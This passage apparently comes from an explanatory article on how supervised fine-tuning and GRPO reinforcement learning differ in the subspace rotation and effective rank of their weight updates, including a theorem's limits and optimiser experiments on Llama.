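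Subtraction also makes the subspace rotate faster because it removes what the answers share, which would otherwise pull successive updates in similar directions and hold the subspace steady. Each update then depends more on how the answers in that particular group happen to differ. A higher learning rate adds rotation from noise, and adds more of it when there is no subtraction, which narrows the gap in rotation speed.

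Liu and colleagues prove these trends for suitable ranges of learning rates, but the proof assumes plain SGD, groups of two and a very large number of irrelevant dimensions, whereas their experiments used Adam on language models. The theorem also does not cover the highest rate they tested, where the effective rank under SFT fell again. The theorem therefore offers a plausible explanation for the pattern, but does not show that the same mechanism operates in Llama or Qwen.

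They also tested the idea by designing an optimiser for each method. The SFT version spreads the update more evenly over directions, and the GRPO version encourages movement outside the current subspace. On school mathematics with the three-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy averaged over three seeds rose from 43.0% to 45.7% for SFT and from 42.4% to 47.7% for GRPO. The SFT gain is several times its standard error, but the GRPO gain is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The gains are encouraging, but the optimisers may work for reasons other than the ones that inspired them.

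The learning rate can change the result, as in the comparisons of SFT and DPO. Studies often use a lower rate for reinforcement learning than for SFT. At the lowest rate, SFT and GRPO both became more concentrated but rotated at different speeds. At the middle rates, their effective ranks moved in opposite directions.

Fast rotation can coexist with the nearly straight paths of RLVR because the two measures treat weak directions differently. For example, the changes at two checkpoints could each have 95% of their squared length along the same direction, with the remaining 5% spread over 15 directions that are entirely different in the two. The cosine between the changes would be 0.95, so the path would look almost straight. The subspace overlap would be only 1/16, because it counts all 16 directions equally.
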